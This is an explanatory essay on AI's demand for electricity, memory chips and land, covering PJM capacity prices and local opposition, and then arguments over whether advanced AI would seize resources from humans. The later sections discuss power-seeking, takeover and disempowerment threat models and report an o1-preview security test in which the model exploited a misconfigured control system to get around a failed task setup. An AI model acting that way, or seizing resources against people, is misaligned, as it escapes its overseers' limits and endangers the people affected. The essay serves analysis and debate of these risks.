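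Until factories in space or on the Moon can make most of this equipment, the metals, rocket fuel and manufacturing capacity will have to come from Earth. Satellites in low orbits usually burn up when they fall, so their copper and gallium would be lost to recycling. Orbital data centres would need as many AI processors and memory chips as those on the ground, so they would not ease the present memory shortage.

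## How AI competes with people for power, water and materials today

AI operators compete with other users mainly by paying more. Households rarely see this happen because their utility buys the power and passes on the cost months or years later. Laptop buyers notice sooner because the same few companies make memory chips for laptops and AI servers.

### What AI operators can afford to pay

Binder's cost figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* are for a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips that draws about 12 kW, or 1.5 kW per chip. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour and customers rent it 80% of the time, the operator earns

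$2.50 × 0.8 ÷ 1.5 kW = $1.33 per kWh

Binder puts electricity at 3.8% of an AI operator's revenue, which works out to about 5 cents per kWh. If that price doubled, the operator would spend about 4% more of its revenue on electricity. An aluminium smelter uses about 15,000 kWh per tonne, so at $3,000 a tonne it earns 20 cents per kWh. The same price increase would take a quarter of its revenue. A home using 8,760 kWh a year would pay $438 more per year.

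The most an operator would pay for electricity depends on whether it already owns the chips. If it does, it should keep them running as long as they earn more than they cost to run. Binder puts operating costs at about 45% of revenue. Without electricity they are 41%, which leaves 59% of revenue, or 78 cents per kWh, to pay for power. Power would have to cost about 15 times as much before switching the chips off made sense.

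A company deciding whether to buy a server also has to recover its price. The example below assumes that the server lasts five years and the building and power equipment 20:

| Per server, per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rental revenue | $140,000 |
| Operating costs without electricity | −$58,000 |
| Server, $275,000 over 5 years | −$55,000 |
| Building, cooling and power equipment, $150,000 over 20 years | −$7,500 |
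| Left for electricity, interest and profit | about $20,000 |

That is 19 cents per kWh, about what the IEA says on-site gas power costs. The average debt over the equipment's life is roughly half the purchase price, and 8% interest on it would take another $17,000, leaving less than 3 cents per kWh. On these figures, AI companies can outbid almost anyone for power to run existing chips, but new chips barely pay for themselves even with cheap power.

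In the long-run result, each 10-cent change in a chip's hourly rent changes what the operator can pay for power by 5.3 cents per kWh. Binder's 45% comes from American statistics on ordinary data processing firms and includes advertising, so it may be too high for a company that rents out chips. Companies that sell AI services can also earn more from a chip than its rental price. If AI revenue disappointed investors, though, new data centres would lose their advantage over other buyers of power long before existing ones shut down.

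### Electricity bills in the PJM region

PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its customers pay for electricity and also pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the price for this availability in a capacity auction, normally three years ahead. It forecasts the peak and accepts plants' offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough capacity. Every plant it accepts receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer.

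Under this rule, a small increase in demand can raise the total cost a lot. Suppose PJM buys 100 units of capacity at $100 each, for $10,000. If it needs one more unit and the next plant's owner offers it at $180, PJM pays $180 for all 101 units. A 1% increase in demand then raises the total cost by 82%, to $18,180.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, includes estimates by PJM's independent market monitor of how new large loads, mostly data centres, changed the result of each auction. The monitor estimated that in the auction for 2026/27, those loads raised the total cost by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%.

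| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt-day in most of PJM | Increase in total cost due to large loads | Their share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 174% | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 82% | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 66% | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 62% | 38% |

The price for 2024/25 had been $28.92. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the four auctions in the table to data centres. Customers did not pay all of that, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price.

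Their share has fallen partly because a price cap has applied since the 2026/27 auction. Without the cap, large loads would have raised the cost for 2027/28 by 283%. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026), whose governor took the legal action that led to the cap, estimates that the latest price could otherwise have exceeded $554 and puts the saving at about $207 per household.

High prices have attracted few new power plants. PJM (2026) reports that only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW it bought in July came from new plants or upgrades to old ones, so nearly all the money goes to existing plants. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study in which new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from a connection request to an agreement. PJM also ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard, so customers are paying more for a less secure supply.

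At $325 per megawatt-day, each kilowatt of capacity costs $119 a year. A home that draws 3 kW at the peak would account for $356 a year, compared with $32 at the 2024/25 price. The monitor estimates that data centres are responsible for about $135 of the $356. How much of the capacity cost reaches customers' bills depends on the state and the utility. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, when the ninefold jump in the capacity price took effect. PJM (2025) expected the next, much smaller increase to add 1.5% to 5% to some customers' bills.

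The monitor assigns the cost to data centres because they are the newest demand. Removing the same amount of air-conditioning demand would have lowered the price just as much. Singling out data centres is still reasonable, because PJM expects them to account for about 30 of the 32 GW of growth in peak demand from 2024 to 2030.

The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 covered by *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centers' 9% share was $5.1 billion. The total rose by about $18 billion, so even if the whole $5.1 billion were new, most of the increase would have other causes.

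In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM instead. They estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. Both explanations could be partly right, because when supply is tight, overestimating how much capacity the grid needs raises the price just as a new data centre does.

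Customers are also paying for data centres that may never open. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for ones not yet built. Forecasts of their demand have erred in both directions. In summer 2025, large loads in two of PJM's zones used 12% to 14% more power than forecast, but in three others none of the expected load appeared.

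Utilities have since lowered their forecasts. In November 2026, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. They feared billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### When new demand lowers bills

Data centres can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, because the owner has to pay for lines and power plants however much people use them. If fixed costs are *F* a year, sales are *Q* and each kWh costs *v* to generate, then

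average price = F/Q + v

A utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year, annual sales of 10 TWh and generating costs of 4 cents per kWh would charge an average of 14 cents per kWh to cover its costs. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh a year and the utility has enough spare capacity, the average falls to 12.3 cents. If the utility has to spend $500 million a year on new plants and lines, the average rises to 16.5 cents. The average rises above 14 cents only if that spending exceeds $200 million a year, or 10 cents per new kWh, which is the fixed cost per kWh of existing sales.

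US retail electricity prices up to 2024 mostly fit the favourable case. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, examines why prices changed differently from state to state. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of related work by their employer, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, prices from 2019 to 2024 fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where demand shrank.

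This is a correlation, and cause could run the other way, because companies that need a lot of power choose states where it is cheap. It also comes from a period when most grids had spare capacity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* explains that additional supply was fairly cheap in those years and most cost increases came from power lines, with PJM as an exception. The title slide of Wiser's *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) says future prices "could go either way".

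The IEA draws the same distinction between grids with surplus supply and tight ones. It says steady demand can lower the price of each unit of electricity, just as filling an aeroplane lets an airline charge less per seat. Data centres can provide that demand, but they arrive faster than utilities can build new capacity, and at first they often use much less power than they requested. Until their use catches up, other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity.

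### Memory chips, gas turbines and bitcoin

Consumer electronics is the clearest case of an industry losing materials to AI. High-bandwidth memory needs three times as much silicon per gigabyte as laptop memory, so an AI processor unit with 1,000 gigabytes uses wafers that could have supplied the memory for about 190 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

AI's owners can also pay far more for those wafers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for about $17,500 a year at Binder's price. That works out to $73 a year for the silicon that would have made one gigabyte of ordinary memory. An $800 laptop with 16 gigabytes brings in a one-time $50 per gigabyte, which also has to cover the screen, battery and everything else.

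If memory cost $2.50 a gigabyte before prices rose tenfold, the 16 gigabytes in a laptop would have gone from $40 to $400. Most manufacturers buy on contracts that reduce the increase, and they can also install less memory in each device. Cheap phones are affected most because memory is a larger part of their cost. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main memory makers, announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets.

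AI is only one of several reasons gas turbines are scarce and expensive. Another is that countries are replacing oil and coal with gas. Lahvis and colleagues report that American gas plants due for completion in 2026 and 2027 cost about $1,100 to $1,400 per kilowatt, while estimates for new ones had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt by early 2026. A town that needs a gas plant for its residents has to pay the higher price too. The report also cites an analysis of how the shortage is adding to the difficulties of gas projects in Vietnam and the Philippines, which have far less money to bid against American developers.

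Bitcoin miners have chosen to give up power to AI. In 2024 the miner Core Scientific began converting sites to host AI chips for CoreWeave, which rents out computing. Mining earns very roughly 10 cents per kWh, and a miner can make more by leasing its grid connection for AI. There is much less evidence of factories closing because data centres took their power. Smelters would be the most likely to close, since a long-term power contract protects them only until it expires.

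### Votes and water disputes

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and nearly all the results went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

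Measures reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these results do not reflect national opinion. But they can change what gets built. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that moratoriums, new taxes and cancelled projects could make lending to data centres riskier, which would raise the cost of projects even in towns that want them.

Disputes outside the United States have more often been about water. In February 2024, a Chilean court partly revoked Google's permit for the Cerrillos data centre, the site whose water use Hao and Masley argue about, because the company had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the project with an air-cooled design. It made a similar change to a data centre in Uruguay after protests during the 2023 drought, when tap water in Montevideo turned salty.

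Local people won both disputes over water. The switch to air cooling was probably good, even though it needs more electricity, because a shortage of drinking water is hard to fix during a drought.

### Export restrictions and war

Governments also restrict who can buy the materials and equipment. China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024, and suspended that ban in November 2025. The IEA reports that recent trade restrictions have covered minerals used in power electronics and in the batteries that smooth AI's power demand. Chargers, radar and optical networks need some of the same minerals, so restrictions aimed at a rival's technology companies also affect other buyers.

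A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers data centres outside China that Chinese developers had been renting. Controls like these mostly determine which countries get AI, and they free little electricity or memory for households because other AI companies are waiting to buy the chips.

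Data centres have become targets in war. The IEA says that attacks in conflict zones show they are critical infrastructure, and that the conflict in the Middle East could influence where companies build new ones. A large campus is hard to hide, costs tens of billions of dollars and may run computer systems for banks and hospitals as well as AI. Attackers therefore have military and economic reasons to strike one, even if they don't care how much power it uses.

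### Who pays under each remedy

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. Everyone pays the same auction price, so a company's demand raises everyone else's bills even if it pays its own in full.

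Bowring wants large data centres to contract for their own power plants. For those that don't, PJM would buy capacity in separate auctions, with 15-year contracts. This would move the higher price and the risk of bad forecasts from households to data centres, but only if the plants were new. If a data centre contracted with an existing nuclear plant, supply in the main auction would fall along with demand, and other customers would gain little.

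Long contracts also carry risk. AI servers last about five years, so a data centre could close in its sixth year with nine years of payments left. Other customers might have to make those payments unless the owner had put up a deposit or a guarantee.

A special tariff can make large users pay for the power lines built for them, much as a separate auction would make them pay for power plants. For up to 12 years, American Electric Power's tariff in Ohio makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. This moves the cost of unused lines from other customers to the data centres. It also discourages speculative requests, which is probably why the queue there shrank by more than half. Such tariffs don't change the capacity price, because PJM sets it for the whole region.

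Authority over who pays is split between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale markets, and the states, which set the rates that households pay. In August, PJM proposed buying extra capacity to cover its shortfall, but said that success depended on states protecting their customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC approved only part of the plan because it was concerned about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

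By November, the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, down from 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The delay may have saved customers from paying for plants they didn't need.

The price cap moves money from power plant owners to customers. It is the quickest way to limit bills, but it weakens the incentive to build plants, so supply may become less reliable later. Because few new plants can connect soon at any price, the cap is reasonable for a few years, but keeping it longer would be a bad trade.

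Flexible connections shift the risk of power cuts to the data centre. PJM is developing a version called "Connect and Manage", and *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes the curtailment rules it is preparing. Operators could probably afford the cuts. At Binder's rental price, switching off for 22 hours a year, as in Norris's study, would lose $29 of revenue per kilowatt, compared with a capacity charge of $119. If flexible data centres didn't have to pay that charge, they would save more than they lost with up to 89 hours of cuts a year.

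Some operators would lose more than the rent, because their customers expect service at all hours. They might run diesel generators during the cuts, which would pollute their neighbours' air. Batteries would avoid that. Flexibility is still the most promising of these remedies, because it reduces the number of power plants the grid needs rather than only changing who pays for them.

A data centre that generates all its own power stays out of the capacity auction and needs no new transmission lines, but its neighbours get the noise and exhaust of a gas plant. It also increases competition for turbines more than the same load on the grid would, because an isolated site needs its own backup turbines. The data centre pays nothing towards the grid's fixed costs, which matters where the grid has spare capacity.

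A moratorium on data centres protects a town's water, air and land, and gives its officials time to write better rules. The town gives up the tax revenue, and the developer may build elsewhere. A moratorium offers much less protection against higher electricity bills. In July 2026 the capacity price was the same throughout the PJM grid, so a New Jersey town that turned a data centre away would pay just as much for capacity if the developer built it in Ohio.

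## Whether advanced AI systems and humans would fight over resources

AI could take resources from people without being hostile to them. Companies that run AI could outbid people for land and energy, and countries could cut their own people's consumption to keep up with a rival. An AI system with goals of its own could also use force. The seriousness of each threat depends partly on how much people need.

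### What people need

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins et al., 2020) estimates that almost 10 billion people could live decently in 2050 on 149 EJ a year, an average of 4.7 TW. That is over 60% less than people use now. The estimate covers the fuel and electricity that reach users and excludes losses in power plants. Each person would have 15 square metres of living space, 50 litres of water a day, at least 5,000 km of travel a year, and access to schools and hospitals.

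This minimum assumes very efficient technology and little consumption beyond what people need. With less advanced technology and somewhat higher consumption, the total rises to just under 400 EJ a year, or almost 13 TW. Inequality can also double the energy needed (Millward-Hopkins, *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*).

Solar farms could supply 4.7 TW from about 470,000 km², or 0.4% of the world's land. Growing food takes much more land. If everyone ate only grain and wasted none, a hectare yielding four tonnes a year would feed about 18 people, and feeding everyone would take about 5 million km². Farmers now use 16 million km² of cropland, plus about twice that for grazing. A grain field produces about 0.2 W/m² of food energy, a fiftieth of what a solar farm on the same land would produce as electricity. If AI ever competes with people for land,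 people will therefore be most vulnerable in their food supply.

### Outbidding people for land and energy

Korinek (2021) points out that if a machine can do a job, competition pushes the job's wage down to the cost of using the machine. The costs in *The AI Industrial Explosion* give an idea of how low that wage might be. A $30,000 robot draws 1 kW and needs about a thirtieth of a $425,000 server to control it. If both last five years and electricity costs 8 cents per kWh, the robot's work costs about $1.10 an hour before interest and repairs. A person working 2,000 hours a year at that wage would earn about $2,200.

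Robots would also make many goods cheaper, but they can't make more land. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, models output as

Y = F(human labour, machine labour, T)

where *T* is something that nobody can produce more of, such as land or energy. As a simple example, suppose machines are perfect substitutes for workers and output is total labour to the power 0.7 times land to the power 0.3. Adding machines then has these effects:

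| Total labour, human and machine | Output | Wage | Rent on land | Land that a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 times | 25 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.01 |

In this economy, a worker who owns nothing gets poorer while output grows. A household that began with 70% of its income from wages and 30% from land would have 1.9 times its original income in the second row and 7.7 times in the third. The exponents are only illustrative, though, and better technology could raise wages. Korinek concludes that in the long run the gains go to the owners of land and energy.

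A resource shortage that lasted only ten years would still be long enough to ruin people who had nothing but their wages to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about any essential input whose supply producers cannot expand quickly.

The first conflict would be between people who own scarce resources and people who don't. If a company's AI earns a fortune and the shareholders are human, some people get richer. AI systems would compete with humanity as a whole only if they, or companies that nobody really controlled, kept the income and spent it on themselves. Korinek suggests that AI systems could build up wealth under existing property rights by being more productive or more patient than people.

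Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises two long-run possibilities considered by Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. Either the richest people use AI to enhance themselves until they are in effect a separate species, or autonomous machines form their own economy. In both cases, ordinary people would have too few resources to live on unless governments intervene.

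In Korinek's model, unproductive machines use resources that could have supported people, but machines productive enough to add more than they use allow the economy to support more machines and more people. If the amount of land is fixed, this growth has a limit, because each additional machine adds less than the one before.

The world is a long way from the point where AI systems and humans would have to compete for land or energy. Running 10 TW of AI on solar power would take less than 1% of Earth's land, and there is enough desert for far more. People can also still increase the energy supply by building more solar farms.

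If suitable desert ran out or was too remote, though, solar farms could easily outbid food growers for cropland. Today's cropland, divided among almost 10 billion people, comes to about 1,650 square metres each. A solar farm on that plot would generate an average of 16 kW, and at 5 cents per kWh its electricity would sell for about $7,200 a year. The cost of the panels might take half of that, but the rest would still be more than a person earning the robot's wage could pay for food.

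Korinek lists three policies governments could adopt: paying people a regular income, steering technology in directions that help them, or creating a "human reservation" by giving them restricted rights to resources. If people could sell those rights, many would be tempted by a high price and then have to live on money that bought less land each year. A permanent right to a fixed amount of land and energy would stay useful whatever happened to prices. Governments could fund the regular income by taxing land, since the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. These policies would be affordable, but they require governments that still act for their people.

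### The race to reinvest

Competition between countries could weaken that commitment. Binder imagines two countries of equal size, each able to grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting all its output. One does so, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40.

| Time | Size of the country that reinvests everything | Size of the country that reinvests half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
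| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 years | 3,000 | 55 | 55 |

If each country started with half of today's electricity, the leader would have more than 5,000 TW after ten years, close to the 6,000 TW that solar panels on all the world's land could supply. People in the slower country would consume 55 times as much as at the start. They would be extremely rich but would depend on the goodwill of a neighbour 55 times their country's size.

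Supporting people does not have to cost nearly that much. The gap keeps widening because the slower country consumes a fixed *share* of a growing output. If it consumed a fixed *amount* *C* instead, its output *Y* would grow as

dY/dt = 0.8 × (Y − C)

Suppose energy measures output and two rivals each start with 100 TW. One uses 4.7 TW to support 10 billion people and the other supports nobody. The first ends up 4.7% smaller than its rival, and the percentage gap never grows. If each starts with only 10 TW, the first ends up 47% smaller. A basic living for everyone therefore takes a small share of a large automated economy's output, but a large share if the economy is small and has just begun to compete.

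A larger economy doesn't automatically conquer a smaller one. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack, and rivals can agree to limit their growth if each can check what the other is building. Still, a government that feared falling behind would have a reason to keep postponing its people's consumption, a few years at a time.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control this way even if no AI system tried to seize it. About 60% of American output now goes to pay for labour, and about 70% of output is consumer spending. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster competitors. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could also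 use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse.

People might remain rich in absolute terms while a growing share of the economy served purposes other than theirs. In the worse case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities. Suppliers might also stop making things that only people need.

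Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. In these accounts, society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. The November 2026 votes on data centres support this objection, since the industry lost nearly all of them while AI's physical demands were still small.

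But those votes could only keep data centres out of particular places, not limit a rival country's growth. People also have the most bargaining power while employers and armies still need them, so resistance would be most effective before automation was complete. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could be enough to cause major social upheaval. The first serious fighting over AI's resources may well be between groups of people.

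### AI systems that take resources

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to acquire resources (*The basic AI drives*). Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses a chess-playing robot as an example. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy chess books and lessons, so even this harmless goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because getting resources sooner lets it use them for longer and stop others from using them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, self-preservation and information among the proposed subgoals of this kind.

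Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into *n* regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, limited by the resources it holds, and it aims for the final state with the highest total value:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here *sᵢ* is the final state of region *i*. If people live in region 1 and the agent doesn't care what happens there, U₁ is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing directly by changing the region.

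However, suppose the agent has what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch" in that region, a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces more, such as building solar panels. Carrying out the plan can't reduce the total value if the agent has the resources to spare, and it increases the total whenever the extra energy allows a better result elsewhere. The agent is certain to leave the region alone only if U₁ gives it a strong enough reason. It will trade with the people there only as long as trade yields more than force.

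The model proves that an agent's indifference would not protect people, but not that real AI systems will be indifferent or will pursue a fixed goal without limit. It also treats people's resistance as part of how the region responds, instead of giving them choices of their own. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and uses this model as one of its two main examples.

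In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worked, applied similar reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputes the claim that such a system would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky points out that a system collecting all the Sun's light would have to leave a gap to keep the Earth lit, giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would likewise not give up even this small share of sunlight if it got nothing in return.

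Yudkowsky cites a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model as evidence that AI will go to such lengths. The computer the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the target and made it print the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence and unexpected ways of getting what a task requires, but much weaker evidence that a system would keep acquiring resources without limit after finishing the task.

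### Why it might spare people

Trade is one possible protection against conflict. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the gains can be small. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the more productive country one hour of labour in 26. If that country could easily take its neighbour's land, it might gain far more. The principle also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, as Korinek points out in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*.

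A rational AI system that cared only about resources would use force if

p × R − C > G

where *p* is its chance of winning, *R* the value of what it would seize, *C* the cost of fighting and *G* what it would gain from continued peace. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose raising *G* by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Without such rights, each side may expect the other to strike first. With them, an AI system could profit from a long series of exchanges that a war would end.

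Salib and Goldstein's proposal looks most useful while AI still depends on people. As AI became able to replace human work, it would have less to gain from trading with people and a better chance of winning a conflict with them. Property rights would also let AI systems compete with people for land. The proposal would therefore work best alongside Korinek's, under which people would hold some resources that nobody could buy from them.

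Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of Yudkowsky's article on the forum LessWrong, disagree about *C*, the cost of fighting. One side argues that *C* will never be zero because people can fight back. The other replies that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before they knew they were under attack. *C* would then be close to zero, and almost any value of *R* would justify war. That is possible, but it assumes technology that nobody has built.

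A stronger reply to Yudkowsky is that a superintelligence might care about people slightly. One commenter attributes this view to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. Another notes that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, or 0.06% of his $170 billion fortune. That percentage is more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth needs. Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that Arnault chose the recipients, and that nothing makes people an obvious choice for a superintelligence. But people would be asking to keep what they already had, which is a smaller request than asking for a gift, and their role in creating AI would set them apart from other possible recipients.

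Slight concern for people could also be too weak to protect them. If an AI system valued people's survival at one dollar while taking the Earth apart for materials, it would not pay to move them to safety. It might also care about a distorted version of human welfare and keep people alive in conditions they would hate. It is possible to calculate how much an AI system would have to value people's survival to protect them, but not whether it will care about them.

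### When sparing people costs most

Suppose an AI system devoted a trillionth of its energy to keeping people alive. What that would achieve depends enormously on the size of its economy:

| Energy available | People's minimum of 4.7 TW as a share | What one trillionth would supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TW | 47% | 10 watts |
| 100 TW | 4.7% | 100 watts, about what one human body uses |
| 6,000 TW, thin solar film on all land | 0.08% | 6 kilowatts, the minimum for 12 people |
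| All the Sun's output | About a hundred-trillionth | 380 TW |

If AI systems captured the Sun's whole output and cared enough about humans to leave them a trillionth of it, that share would be 80 times the minimum energy people need. Feeding everyone would take about 100 TW, which is less than that share, even if food had to be grown under lamps that turned only 1% of the electricity into something edible. The share would not be enough to spare all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 450 times as much. If the AI systems had only the Earth's energy, leaving humans a trillionth of it would keep almost nobody alive.

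Besides energy, people need farmland and a tolerable climate. Cropland now covers about 11% of all land. An AI system that left cropland alone would lose about 11% of its possible solar power, which an economy doubling every year could replace in two months.

Protecting the climate would delay growth for longer. If film on land adds half a watt of heat for each watt of electricity, limiting the eventual warming to 1°C would cap the supply at about 1,300 TW, roughly a fifth of the ceiling. Staying below that cap would set the same economy back by a little over two years, assuming it could then continue to grow in space.

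The relative benefit of seizing resources also shrinks as an AI economy grows. An AI economy with 10 TW could almost triple its supply by taking the 19 TW that people now obtain, while one with 1,000 TW would gain only 2%. But a small AI economy would probably still need people to run mines and chip factories, and a war could destroy the power plants being fought over. The most dangerous period is likely to begin when AI can maintain its industry without people and end when it can expand easily beyond the Earth. An AI economy that doubled every year would grow from 10 TW to 6,000 TW in about nine years. Moving computing into orbit early could shorten the period in which AI and people have to share land.

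During that period, whether an AI system has rivals might matter more than its attitude to people. A system with no rivals could accept a two-year delay and lose little if it expected to last for millions of years. But if it had a rival that ignored the climate, the same delay would leave the rival nearly five times as large as the system that waited.
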